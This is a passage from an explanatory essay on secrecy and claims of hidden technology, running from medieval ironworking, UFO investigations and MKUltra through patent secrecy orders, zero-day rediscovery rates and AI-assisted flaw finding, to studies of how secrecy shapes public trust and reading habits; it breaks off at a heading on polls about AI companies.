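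Water power does not settle the matter either. *Two medieval bloomery sites in Shropshire* (Young and Poyner, 2014) compared a hand-blown bloomery with a later water-powered one. Their slags were similar, with 46–62% iron oxide at both sites, so the waterwheel seems to have changed the chemistry very little. At Timberholme, even the presence of a waterwheel is uncertain. *4 Low Forge, Wortley, South Yorkshire* (Girbal, 2011) noted that nobody had excavated the site, so there was no dating evidence or physical proof of a water-powered bloomery.

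The story about Henry VIII is even weaker. Blast furnaces reached Britain towards the end of the fifteenth century, according to English Heritage's *Downside Mill, Cobham, Surrey* (2011), so Britain already had them when the abbey closed. Ironmaking at Rievaulx also continued after the closure. Pearson (2019), in *Rievaulx Abbey, Helmsley, North Yorkshire*, found that Lambert Semer, who had rented the abbey's forge, kept working it for the new owner. In about 1577 the site gained what was probably the first blast furnace in northern England.

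Closing the abbey could have delayed that furnace by a few decades at most, and perhaps not at all. Charcoal-fired blast furnaces then operated in England for well over a century without starting an industrial revolution, which also needed coal and steam power. The Cistercians in Yorkshire, a University of Sheffield website, puts the Bradford researchers' view more cautiously, saying the monks were on the verge of developing the technology. None of this evidence suggests that the monks were hiding it.

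### Why craft secrets lasted, and what patents changed

Pamela Long's *Openness, Secrecy, Authorship* (2001) traces how craftsmen in medieval towns came to treat their techniques as property. A guild could limit who learned a trade and punish members who taught outsiders. Much of the knowledge was also hard to write down. A glassmaker judged heat by colour and learned the right movements over years of practice, so a stolen recipe was worth little without someone who could carry it out. This is why Venice worried about emigrants and why workers from Meissen were useful to Vienna.

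Printing made it harder to keep secrets that could be written down. William Eamon's *Science and the Secrets of Nature* (1994) describes the "books of secrets" that became popular in the sixteenth century and gave ordinary readers recipes for medicines, dyes and metalwork. Daniel Jütte's *The Age of Secrecy* (2015) shows that people also bought and sold secrets, often to rulers. Because sellers had to let buyers know that they had a secret, trade tended to keep secrets shallow, meaning that outsiders knew a secret existed but not what it was. The Chamberlens' petition and Hugh's preface fit this pattern.

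Patents gave inventors another way to earn money. A Venetian law of 1474 offered the maker of a new device ten years of protection from imitators. In 1575 Elizabeth I gave the Venetian glassmaker Jacopo Verzelini a 21-year monopoly on making Venetian-style glass in England, provided he taught the craft to English workers. England's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 limited most new patents to 14 years. Early English patents seldom required a detailed description of the invention, so they spread knowledge mostly by bringing skilled people into the country to train others. Written descriptions became normal only in the eighteenth century. Governments later also used the patent system to keep inventions secret.

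A patent would have served the Chamberlens less well than secrecy. It would have protected their forceps for 14 years, while secrecy did so for a century or more. They would also have struggled to catch a rival who used forceps behind a closed bedroom door.

Parliament could have paid for the secret, as the third Peter had hoped. In 1739 it paid Joanna Stephens £5,000 to reveal her cure for bladder stones, and the published recipe was mostly eggshells, snails and soap.

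## Claims of hidden technology that were investigated

Joanna Stephens did have a secret recipe, but that didn't make it a good cure. Anyone who investigates a claim of hidden technology has to find out both whether someone is hiding something and whether it works.

### Recovered alien craft

In July 2023 David Grusch, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, testified under oath to a congressional committee that the government had spent decades recovering crashed craft of non-human origin and trying to copy their technology. He had not seen the craft himself. He said people with direct knowledge of the programme had told him about it, and that officials had refused to give him access.

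The Pentagon already had an office that could check claims of hidden technology. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs. Congress created it in the defence policy law for fiscal 2022 and required a historical report in the next year's law, according to Roll Call's *No evidence of extraterrestrial technology, report finds* (2024).

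For the report's first volume, published in March 2024, AARO reviewed official UFO investigations since 1945, searched classified and open archives, and interviewed about 30 people. It also worked with the officials who oversee the government's most secret programmes. It found "no verifiable evidence" that the government or private companies had been copying alien technology, according to NPR's *Pentagon finds 'no evidence' of alien technology in new UFO report* (2024).

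AARO found evidence against several of the stories it investigated. One witness claimed a former officer had touched an alien spacecraft, but the officer denied it on the record, according to Air & Space Magazine's *U.S. Has 'No Evidence' of Alien Technology, New Pentagon Report Finds*. AARO also had a piece of metal analysed that supposedly came from a crashed craft, and found it was a manufactured alloy of magnesium, zinc and bismuth with no exceptional properties.

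AARO concluded that some of the programmes its witnesses named did not exist, others were real secret programmes unrelated to aliens, and the rest were references to an unjustified programme that the government had shut down. AARO also disclosed Kona Blue, a proposal from the 2010s to look into copying alien technology. The Department of Homeland Security rejected it for lack of merit, according to Universe Today's *Pentagon Report Rules Out UFO Cover-Up, But the Debate Goes On*. Kona Blue's supporters believed that the government had alien craft and hoped the new programme would take over those craft.

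AARO thought much of the story came from a small group of believers who repeated it to one another. If so, the accounts of many witnesses may come from only a few original sources.

### Officials who spread UFO stories

The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had sometimes deliberately encouraged UFO myths. In the 1980s, an Air Force colonel gave fake photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret base in Nevada. After retiring, the colonel told investigators that he had been following orders to draw attention away from the F-117, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Pentagon planted UFO myths to hide secret weapons programs, report finds*.

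The military also misled its own officers. Some were briefed on "Yankee Blue", a fictitious project to copy alien technology. According to Anomaly Archives' *Yankee Blue UFO*, these briefings reportedly continued until the Pentagon ordered a stop in 2023. An officer who had attended one could later describe a secret alien programme without lying. It is unclear whether any of Grusch's sources had received such a briefing.

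NewsNation's *Pentagon spread UFO myths to hide classified projects* reports that the deception went back to the 1950s but may have had no central plan. AARO's investigators knew about some of it, but the Pentagon left it out of the public version of the 2024 report. The *Journal* therefore called that report a cover-up, but not one that concealed aliens.

### The 2026 files

The Pentagon began publishing old UFO files in May 2026. The sixth batch, in September, brought the total to 447, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files*, and none of the new files confirmed extraterrestrial life. In one, a recording from 1952, an Air Force captain said that about 20% of some 800 past cases remained unexplained.

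By the cut-off date of its latest annual report, published in July 2026, AARO had not resolved 205 of the 319 reports it received, according to F-NEWS's *Neuer Pentagon-UFO-Bericht*. It closed 370 cases, including older ones, and attributed all of them to ordinary causes such as balloons, birds, drones and satellites. A new method of analysis identified 238 sightings as light reflecting off satellites.

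That makes it likely, but not certain, that better methods would explain more of the open cases. AARO said that some reports from near sensitive sites described performance beyond known technology, and that it often lacked sensor data from the time of the sighting. Brown (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* that an unresolved case is simply unknown.

Critics don't trust AARO to decide which cases are ordinary. In June 2026, Public's *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video* criticized AARO for being more than two years late with the second volume of its historical report. It also pointed out that AARO's director had denied that a video of a 2023 sighting existed, although one witness said it did.

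### What an agency can prove about itself

AARO belongs to the department that Grusch accused, so its failure to find a programme is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. Its staff could be lying, or other officials could have misled them, as the Swiss intelligence service misled the police about Crypto AG in the 1990s.

How much AARO's report should lower a reader's belief in Grusch's programme depends on how likely AARO would be to report finding nothing if the programme were real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives the programme a 1% chance of being real. If it were real, AARO would still report finding nothing 80% of the time, because someone had deceived it or because it was deceiving the public. If it were not real, AARO would always report finding nothing. The report should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 0.8%. If the 80% were 20% instead, the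 estimate should fall to about 0.2%.

Some of AARO's findings deserve more weight because other people can check them. A chemist can read the analysis of the metal sample, and a reporter can try to find the officer who denied touching a spacecraft. The facts the Pentagon left out were also evidence against aliens, since they explained where some of the stories started.

### Psychic spying

American intelligence agencies began funding research in 1972 into remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or object by thought alone. The work cost about $20 million over more than twenty years, and its final version was called Star Gate. In 1995 the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit organisation, to evaluate it.

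In a typical experiment, a viewer tried to describe a target picture that he could not see. A judge then ranked five pictures, including the target, by how well they matched the description. By chance, the judge would rank the target first a fifth of the time.

The evaluators asked two academics to review the experiments. Jessica Utts, a statistician, found that the viewers had done better than chance could explain, and considered psychic ability well established. Ray Hyman, a psychologist, agreed that luck was an unlikely explanation, but he suspected flaws in the experiments. One was that the research director had done the judging himself.

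The evaluators also interviewed the intelligence officers who had received the viewers' reports, so they could judge the programme's usefulness without settling this dispute. The reports were vague, contained many errors and needed much interpretation. The evaluators found no case in which anyone had used one to guide an operation. Even if Utts was right about the laboratory results, the programme had not given the government a useful way to spy. Edwin May, who directed the research, objected that the evaluators had examined only a small part of the programme's record, but the CIA still ended the programme.

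### Mind control

The CIA started MKUltra in 1953 because it wrongly feared that communist countries had secretly learned to control people's minds. Two American doctors, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, studied the question at the CIA's request. They reported in 1956 that Soviet and Chinese interrogators relied on isolation, exhaustion and constant pressure, not a secret technique.

MKUltra continued regardless. It paid for 149 projects on drugs, hypnosis and other ways to influence behaviour, and some of the subjects did not know they were taking part. In November 1953 CIA officers secretly gave LSD to Frank Olson, an army scientist, who fell to his death from a hotel window nine days later. In Montreal, the CIA helped fund the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, who gave patients repeated electric shocks and kept some of them asleep with drugs for weeks.

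A presidential commission and a Senate committee investigated the CIA's MKUltra program in 1975, but the CIA had destroyed most of the files two years earlier on the orders of its director, Richard Helms. In 1977 a Freedom of Information Act request turned up about 8,000 pages of mostly financial records, which had survived because the CIA stored them elsewhere. The CIA then told the Senate that the program had involved 80 institutions.

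The inquiries found considerable harm but no working method of mind control. According to one CIA document, the agency knew of no effective truth serum or knockout pill as of 1960. The destroyed files could have described a later success, but nothing known about the CIA's interrogations since then suggests it had one.

### How secrecy protects failed projects

Outside critics could check some of the claims about remote viewing because part of the research was public. Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, the physicists who started the research, published some of their experiments in the journal *Nature* in 1974. Two psychologists in New Zealand, David Marks and Richard Kammann, examined the transcripts and found clues to the order of the sessions, such as a viewer mentioning the previous day's target. A judge who knew the order in which the viewers had visited the targets could use these clues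 to match descriptions to places without any psychic ability. Marks and Kammann published their findings in 1978, but the classified work continued for another 17 years.

In a secret project, most people who know enough to criticise the work either do it, fund it or report to someone who does. Scientists elsewhere can't try to repeat the results. An official who hears about one impressive success may never learn how many failures came before it.

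Secrecy also protects researchers from moral criticism. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general wrote that many medical authorities considered research like MKUltra's unethical, so the doctors who took part risked their reputations. Their colleagues might have stopped them if they had worked in the open.

Internal critics sometimes halt or block secret projects. The inspector general's review led the CIA to suspend its drug tests on people who had not consented, and Homeland Security officials turned down Kona Blue before it began. When a government spends twenty years on a secret project, the money and time show only that its funders hoped it would work. An outsider who learns of the project can easily take them as a sign that it did.

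### A secret quantum computer at the NSA

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the rules of quantum physics and let it do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. A large one could find the prime factors that protect messages encrypted with RSA. The NSA would have had good reason to hide such a machine, and some people suspected it already had one.

In January 2014 the *Washington Post* published details from papers that Edward Snowden had taken. The papers described a $79.7 million research programme that included an attempt to build a quantum computer for codebreaking. One goal was to gain full control over two qubits, while breaking RSA would take thousands of reliable ones. The papers indicated that the NSA considered itself roughly level with European laboratories.

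These papers are better evidence than a public denial because the NSA wrote them for the officials who decided its budget, and it did not expect outsiders to read them. An agency might exaggerate its progress to those officials, but it would have little reason to hide a breakthrough from them. The papers do not rule out an even more restricted project, and they do not cover the NSA's work since 2013.

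### The Chronovisor, the Baghdad battery and Tesla's papers

Father Pellegrino Ernetti, an Italian Benedictine monk, claimed to have helped build the Chronovisor, a machine that could show past events, but nobody has produced it. In 1972 an Italian magazine printed a picture supposedly taken with the machine, showing Christ on the cross. Readers found that it matched a mirror image of a postcard of a modern carving in a church in central Italy.

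The Baghdad battery is a clay jar, probably around 2,000 years old, that archaeologists found in Iraq in the 1930s. It contained a copper tube and an iron rod. Copies filled with vinegar or grape juice produce about a volt or less, which shows that the jar could have worked as a battery, but not that anyone used it as one. Archaeologists have not found any wires, or any devices that such a jar could have powered, and similar jars may have held scrolls.

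The inventor Nikola Tesla claimed he had designed a powerful beam weapon. After he died in New York in January 1943, the US government seized his belongings and asked John Trump, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine his papers. Trump spent a few days on them and judged that Tesla's work in his last years was mostly speculative and promotional, with no workable new methods. A box that supposedly held part of a secret weapon contained ordinary equipment for measuring electrical resistance. People who believe the weapon was real have a reason to distrust Trump, because he was working for the government during a war. But the papers later went to a museum in Belgrade, and nobody has built the weapon from them since.

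### A directed-energy weapon behind Havana syndrome

In late 2016 American officials in Havana began to report headaches, dizziness and other symptoms. More than 1,500 American officials around the world have since reported similar experiences, according to CBS News' *Device that may be tied to "Havana Syndrome" obtained by U.S. government*. Some victims and investigators believe Russia attacked at least some of these officials with a weapon that emits pulses of microwaves or radio waves. In this case the American government is accused of hiding evidence of another country's technology.

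Several findings support the idea that such a weapon could exist. In 2022 a panel of experts convened by the intelligence agencies concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the main features of the reported cases. *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret 'Havana syndrome' device in Norway* describes a Norwegian government scientist who was a leading opponent of this theory. In 2024 he built a device that emitted microwave pulses and tested it on himself to show that it was harmless. He developed neurological symptoms, although one person familiar with the test said they did not match a classic case.

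The United States then bought a different device, which emits pulsed radio waves and fits in a backpack. The Pentagon provided more than $15 million for the mission to get it from a Russian criminal network, according to CBS News. Confidential sources in CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome* say the military tested it on rats and sheep. The device contains some Russian parts, but Strobel and Nakashima report that the government had not established who built it. Nobody has linked it to a particular incident.

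The case for actual attacks is more circumstantial. Martí Noticias' *Nuevo libro sigue el rastro de Rusia en La Habana* reports that some victims had worked against Russian interests, and that the investigative journalist Christo Grozev found that officers of a Russian military intelligence unit had travelled near the places and times of several incidents. This evidence is hard to weigh without knowing how often the same officers travelled without anyone falling ill. With so many reported cases in dozens of countries, some matches would occur by chance.

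Sceptics also have evidence. American agencies intercepted conversations in which adversaries expressed surprise at the incidents and denied involvement. *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* (Lillis, 2026) reports that the victims' symptoms vary and that officials have attributed the vast majority of cases to other causes. An internal FBI report from 2019 suggested "social contagion" (*The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'*, Business Standard, 2026). In 2024 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health found no consistent differences between brain scans of about 80 patients and those of similar healthy people. But doctors had examined some patients long after their symptoms began, so a temporary injury could have healed.

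In 2023 the intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. Most of them still thought so in January 2025, but two had changed their judgements. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign country had used a novel weapon on a small group of victims, according to KION. The other saw the same chance that a foreign country had such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that the country had used it in any of the reported incidents. Both agencies had low confidence in these judgements.

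In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office said that relevant intelligence had been left out, that alternative analysis had been suppressed, and that the assessments relied on an ethically flawed medical study. Her decision weakened the official case against a foreign attack, but flaws in that case wouldn't show that an attack took place. A month later the Pentagon announced that it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected and had renamed its investigating team after directed energy, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). Officials in the Biden administration had also supported compensation while calling the cause a mystery, so the payments don't establish the cause either.

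The journalists Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados argue in a 2026 book that Russia was behind at least some of the incidents, but they concede that there is no conclusive proof. They blame the alleged cover-up on bureaucratic dysfunction, careerism and political fear rather than an organised plot. Grimes's formula can't test a cover-up of this kind, because officials who each avoid an awkward subject do not share a secret that one of them could leak.

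An order from a Russian commander, or a device recovered at the scene of an incident, could prove that an attack took place. Proving that none of the more than 1,500 incidents was an attack would be much harder.

### How the claims turned out

| Claim | Main check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Secret programmes with alien craft | AARO's archive search and interviews | No capability found; some were real secrets misdescribed |
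| Recent UFO sightings | AARO's case reviews | Mostly ordinary objects among closed cases; many unresolved |
| Remote viewing | Outside evaluation for the CIA | A real programme that did not work |
| Mind control | Commission, Senate inquiries and surviving records | A real programme that did not work and harmed people |
| NSA quantum computer | Leaked internal papers | A real research programme with no working codebreaker |
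| Chronovisor | Comparison with a postcard | No capability |
| Baghdad battery | Excavation and working copies | No evidence that anyone used it as a battery |
| Tesla's beam weapon | An engineer's review of his papers | No capability |
| Weapon behind Havana syndrome | Intelligence, medical and press investigations | Unresolved |

Famous claims are not a fair sample, so the table can't show how often rumours of hidden technology are true. A similar table made in 1994 would have listed the Crypto AG claim as unresolved. A real secret lay behind several of the false or exaggerated claims. People were right that the government was hiding something in the Nevada desert and that the CIA was experimenting on minds, but they were wrong about what the government had or how well it worked.

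### Questions for judging a new claim

Four questions help to separate likely claims from unlikely ones:

1. Has the technology left physical traces that an outsider can examine?
2. Has anyone independently found the same thing, or at least come close?
3. Has the supposed holder done anything that would be difficult without it?
4. Who gains if people believe the claim?

The table applies them to Crypto AG, using what various people knew by 1994, and to the Chronovisor.

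| Question | Crypto AG's weakened machines | The Chronovisor |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | A machine's circuits did not match its manual | A photograph that matched a postcard |
| Independent discovery | Swiss intelligence was learning to read the weak machines | None, and no known physics suggests how to build one |
| Use in the world | President Reagan described the contents of Libyan messages in 1986 | The Church gained no visible knowledge of the past |
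| Who gains from belief | Rival manufacturers and perhaps a dismissed salesman, but not the Swiss army's experts | Ernetti gained attention and the magazine gained a story |

The answers make the claim about Crypto AG plausible but don't prove it, and the Swiss police reached roughly the same conclusion. Different officials held much of the evidence, so an ordinary citizen would have had less of it to judge from.

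The last question is the easiest to misuse, because people can profit from true claims, and a false claim may benefit the group that supposedly holds the technology. The Air Force, for example, benefited when people near Area 51 talked about flying saucers instead of stealth aircraft.

The questions are also better at supporting a claim than at ruling one out. Someone who asked them about public-key cryptography at GCHQ in 1974 would have found no physical traces, rediscovery or visible use, even though the secret was real. Negative answers are therefore strong evidence against a claim that would require factories, test flights or wreckage, but much weaker evidence against an idea that three mathematicians could write down.

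## Measured effects of secrecy on invention, security and public opinion

Records from the American patent system offer one way to measure how hiding a technology affects everyone else. An investigation can show whether a hidden technology exists, but not these effects.

### What a secrecy order does

Inventors normally get patent protection in return for publishing how their inventions work. A secrecy order suspends that exchange. If a government agency decides that publication would harm national security, the US Patent and Trademark Office must not publish the application or grant the patent, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who talks about the invention risks a fine and up to two years in prison.

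According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest secrecy orders ban exports but let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. The strictest treat the patent application as classified, even if the inventor has never worked for the government.

Patent office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects, and the current list is itself classified. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) points out that the 1971 version, now public, included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical warfare agents. Private inventors may therefore have no warning of a secrecy order and never learn the reason for it. They can ask the office to lift the order, but a defence agency makes the decision. They can also claim compensation, a right that a 1980 congressional report called "more illusory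 than real". However, two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015.

In Pozen's terms the programme is a shallow secret, because anyone can look up how many orders exist. The individual inventions may be deep secrets. The patent office's counts appear in Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
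|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The only figures for fiscal 2025 are second-hand. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors.

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force. The increase does not necessarily mean that inventors made more breakthroughs, since 145 of the 356 new orders were of the mildest kind. The total number of orders in effect has also changed less than the recent rise suggests. It was 5,909 in 1993 and 5,792 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

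The government lifted 81 of about 6,000 orders in those five years. At that rate, lifting them all would take several centuries.

### Eleven thousand wartime secrets

The largest natural experiment comes from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 the patent office imposed about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one in every 25 applications. The orders covered radar, codes, synthetic rubber and much else. The office lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most on nuclear inventions.

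Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archives to identify 8,475 of these applications, excluding those from the Manhattan Project. He measured how much later inventors built on each one by counting citations, which are the references a patent makes to earlier patents on closely related inventions.

Gross compared patents kept secret for longer with those kept secret for less time, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy and a comparison with public patents would have been skewed. Patents with secrecy orders eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. An application from 1940 could have spent five years in secret, while one from the spring of 1945 spent only months. If secrecy discouraged later work, the early applications should have done worse than the late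 ones, relative to ordinary patents of the same age in the same field.

Gross found that, among inventors without a wartime research contract from the government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. He found no such effect for contractors, perhaps because they could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. He also found no effect for applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret, so the review itself was probably not the cause.

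The gap was widest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that the country missed a generation of improvements that inventors might have made in the 1940s, but that people did not permanently forget the secret inventions.

This evidence is limited because American patents only began listing citations in February 1947, so Gross could not see citations from patents granted during the war. He therefore also traced the spread of new technical words such as "radar", which first appeared in the title of a patent filed in March 1942. Among inventors without government contracts, words that began in patents kept secret for longer spread less than words that began in those kept secret for less time. The sample was small, with 561 word stems.

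### What happened to the firms

Secrecy orders also changed what firms chose to work on. Firms that received many orders in one field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time.

Patent records can't show whether they did less research or kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because a switch from patents to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms.

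To test whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched five catalogues published by the chemical company Du Pont between 1938 and 1956 for 572 word stems from wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the stems from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The test covered one company in one industry, and customers may have been able to buy something similar elsewhere.

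A secrecy order could also cause a firm to lose patent rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing patent protection in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order forbade. Other firms may have benefited. Under such a policy, a large company with established products learns less about its rivals' ideas but also faces fewer new competitors.

### Did the wartime orders keep the secrets?

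Gross also tested whether the policy kept information about the inventions from spreading. He tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in wartime patent titles, searching the full text of other patents and millions of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in these texts than words from public ones. After the secrecy orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped.

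This suggests that the orders kept the technology out of open publications. It doesn't show that they kept it from spies, because spies don't publish what they steal. The military was also classifying its own work at the time, so the patent orders weren't the only barrier.

A few of the inventions stayed secret long after the war. Two patent applications for cryptographic inventions were granted only in 2000, more than half a century after they were filed.

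Secrecy orders may be less effective today. American law lets inventors publish an invention and then apply for a patent within a set period, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions that allow this. Nestor argues that these rules weaken secrecy orders because the invention may already be public when the order arrives.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Wartime results may not apply to ordinary years, and Gross compared longer secrecy with shorter secrecy rather than with none. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri addressed both problems in *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024). They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under a secrecy order.

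The researchers counted citations to the older patents on which each secret invention had built, since people could not cite the secret patents without knowing about them. Suppose an engineer improves a published antenna design and receives a secrecy order. If the improvement had been public, other people would have developed it further, and many of their patents would also have cited the original antenna patent. Without those later patents, the original should receive fewer citations.

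They matched each of these older patents with others whose successors had stayed public. Matched patents had to share a technical class and year, and have exactly the same number of citations up to the secrecy order. The main analysis covered only orders longer than three years, because patents at the time took about two years to appear anyway. That left 505 older patents linked to secret inventions and 1,244 for comparison.

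While the secrecy lasted, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations per patent than the second. The researchers report this as a 41% reduction, relative to the sample's average of 3.31. Secrecy had already lowered that average, however, and dividing by the comparison group's average of 3.72 gives about 36%. A statistical model designed for counts gave a 29% reduction, while a stricter matching procedure gave 50%.

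The gap persisted after publication. In the next five years, the older patents linked to secret inventions gained an average of 1.34 citations, while the comparison group gained 2.51. The researchers estimated the shortfall over the whole period at 45%.

The researchers also ran the test on secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. These orders should have had no effect, since the patents would not have appeared any sooner without them, and the researchers found no significant effect. This makes it less likely that the main result comes from some peculiarity of inventions that attract secrecy orders.

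Citations fell more among firms without defence contracts, which had less reason to expect a secrecy order. This makes it less likely that the decline arose because defence firms kept inventing but stopped filing patents. Patents with similar wording also became rarer, so the result does not depend on citations alone.

### How far the patent results reach

Citations fell by 41%, but inventors' total output may have fallen by less, because some of them may have worked on other things that were just as useful. In EPFL's *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024), de Rassenfosse said that knowledge creation had "taken a different path" and cautioned that the results concern a particular set of patents.

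The study also illustrates the selection problem, because its full sample contains only secrecy orders that the government had lifted. Those orders lasted 4.1 years on average. Thousands of others are still in force, and the government has lately lifted only about 16 a year. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the inventions still under orders are more important or merely forgotten.

These inventors had wanted to publish. A company that chooses secrecy can often still sell its product, as the glassmakers of Murano did, so Gross's findings about lost sales have little bearing on such companies. The loss of follow-on work is more likely to apply, since outsiders can't build on a method they haven't seen, whoever decided to hide it.

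### Secret software flaws

Software flaws offer a more direct way to measure rediscovery. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. Someone who finds one can report it, or keep it secret and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Intelligence agencies have kept some zero-days secret for spying, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

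Two teams estimated in 2017 how often outsiders find software flaws that a group is keeping secret. One team, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that an exploit and its underlying flaw last 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine years.

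In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that two or more people independently discovered a much higher share of flaws, 15% to 20%, within a year. They used records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. At a constant yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, the chance that nobody else finds a flaw within five years is about 75%. That chance falls to about 44% at a rate of 15% and 33% at 20%.

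Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. RAND studied flaws held by specialists who wanted exploits that would keep working, and who may have preferred flaws that were hard to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, often for a reward. Many people who look for such flaws search the same popular programs with similar tools, so they tend to find the same ones.

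Each method also misses some rediscoveries. RAND could detect a rediscovery only if it left a public trace, so it would have missed a foreign agency that found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Herr and his colleagues could count duplicate reports only where a company had recorded them. Neither team could measure how often two secret stockpiles contained the same flaw, which is what an agency most needs to know.

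RAND's two numbers don't fit a simple model either. If outsiders found a constant 5.7% of flaws a year and nothing else ended a flaw's life, the average life would be about 17 years, not 6.9. So the rate must have varied, or some flaws' lives ended in other ways. Either would be a problem for a formula that adds a single rediscovery rate to the risk of leaks.

Leaks can do more harm than rediscovery. The NSA reportedly spent more than five years using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Keeping the flaw secret contributed to the harm to these hospitals, whatever intelligence the NSA gained from it.

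### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

Both 2017 estimates are out of date because they predate AI models that search for flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An early test suggests how such models could change the rate. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model code containing a Linux flaw that he had already found by hand. The model found the flaw in eight of a hundred runs.

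Each run is cheap, and at a success rate of 8%, someone who ran the model twenty times would have about an 81% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would still have to pick out the right answer from the false alarms. Heelan had also chosen which code to show the model, and when he gave it much more code, it found the flaw in only one of a hundred runs.

In July 2025, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about until then. This happened outside the laboratory, but it was not a fully independent rediscovery because Google's analysts already had signs that an attack was coming.

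If many people search with the same few models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and secret stockpiles will lose value faster. A group with a much better private model could temporarily avoid this by finding flaws that public models miss. Heelan's test and Google's case show that AI can rediscover flaws, but neither gives a yearly rediscovery rate to compare with 5.7% or 15–20%.

### Why people trust secret information

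Secrecy can also change how people judge what they are told. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd proposed and tested a heuristic, or mental shortcut, in which people treat secrecy as a sign of quality.

In three experiments on foreign policy, researchers told some participants that a piece of information was secret and others that it was public. People judged the information to be better when they thought it was secret, and gave it more weight in their own decisions. They also judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions were based on secret information.

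The shortcut is sometimes reasonable, because governments do try to classify valuable information. But labelling weak information secret can make it persuasive, which may help explain why officials kept paying for remote viewing or believed a briefing about a fictitious alien programme. The experiments did not test this directly. They used hypothetical decisions about foreign policy, not technology, and participants could read the information themselves. People who hear only that a company has a secret model have no such information to read, and may react differently.

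### What people stop reading

Learning about a secret programme can also change behaviour. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined what people read on Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when the press began publishing Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. Penney chose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects that readers might fear would attract attention, and tracked their monthly views from the start of 2012 to the summer of 2014.

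Views fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. They had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterwards. Penney saw no comparable change in groups of articles on less sensitive subjects, so a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic probably doesn't explain the decline.

The data are counts of page views, not people, and can't show why anyone stayed away. Interest in terrorism may have fallen for other reasons at about the same time, but a sudden drop in that month is hard to explain without the disclosures.

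The surveillance had been going on for years before this drop, but readers could react to it only once the secret became shallow.

### Polls about concealment and AI companies

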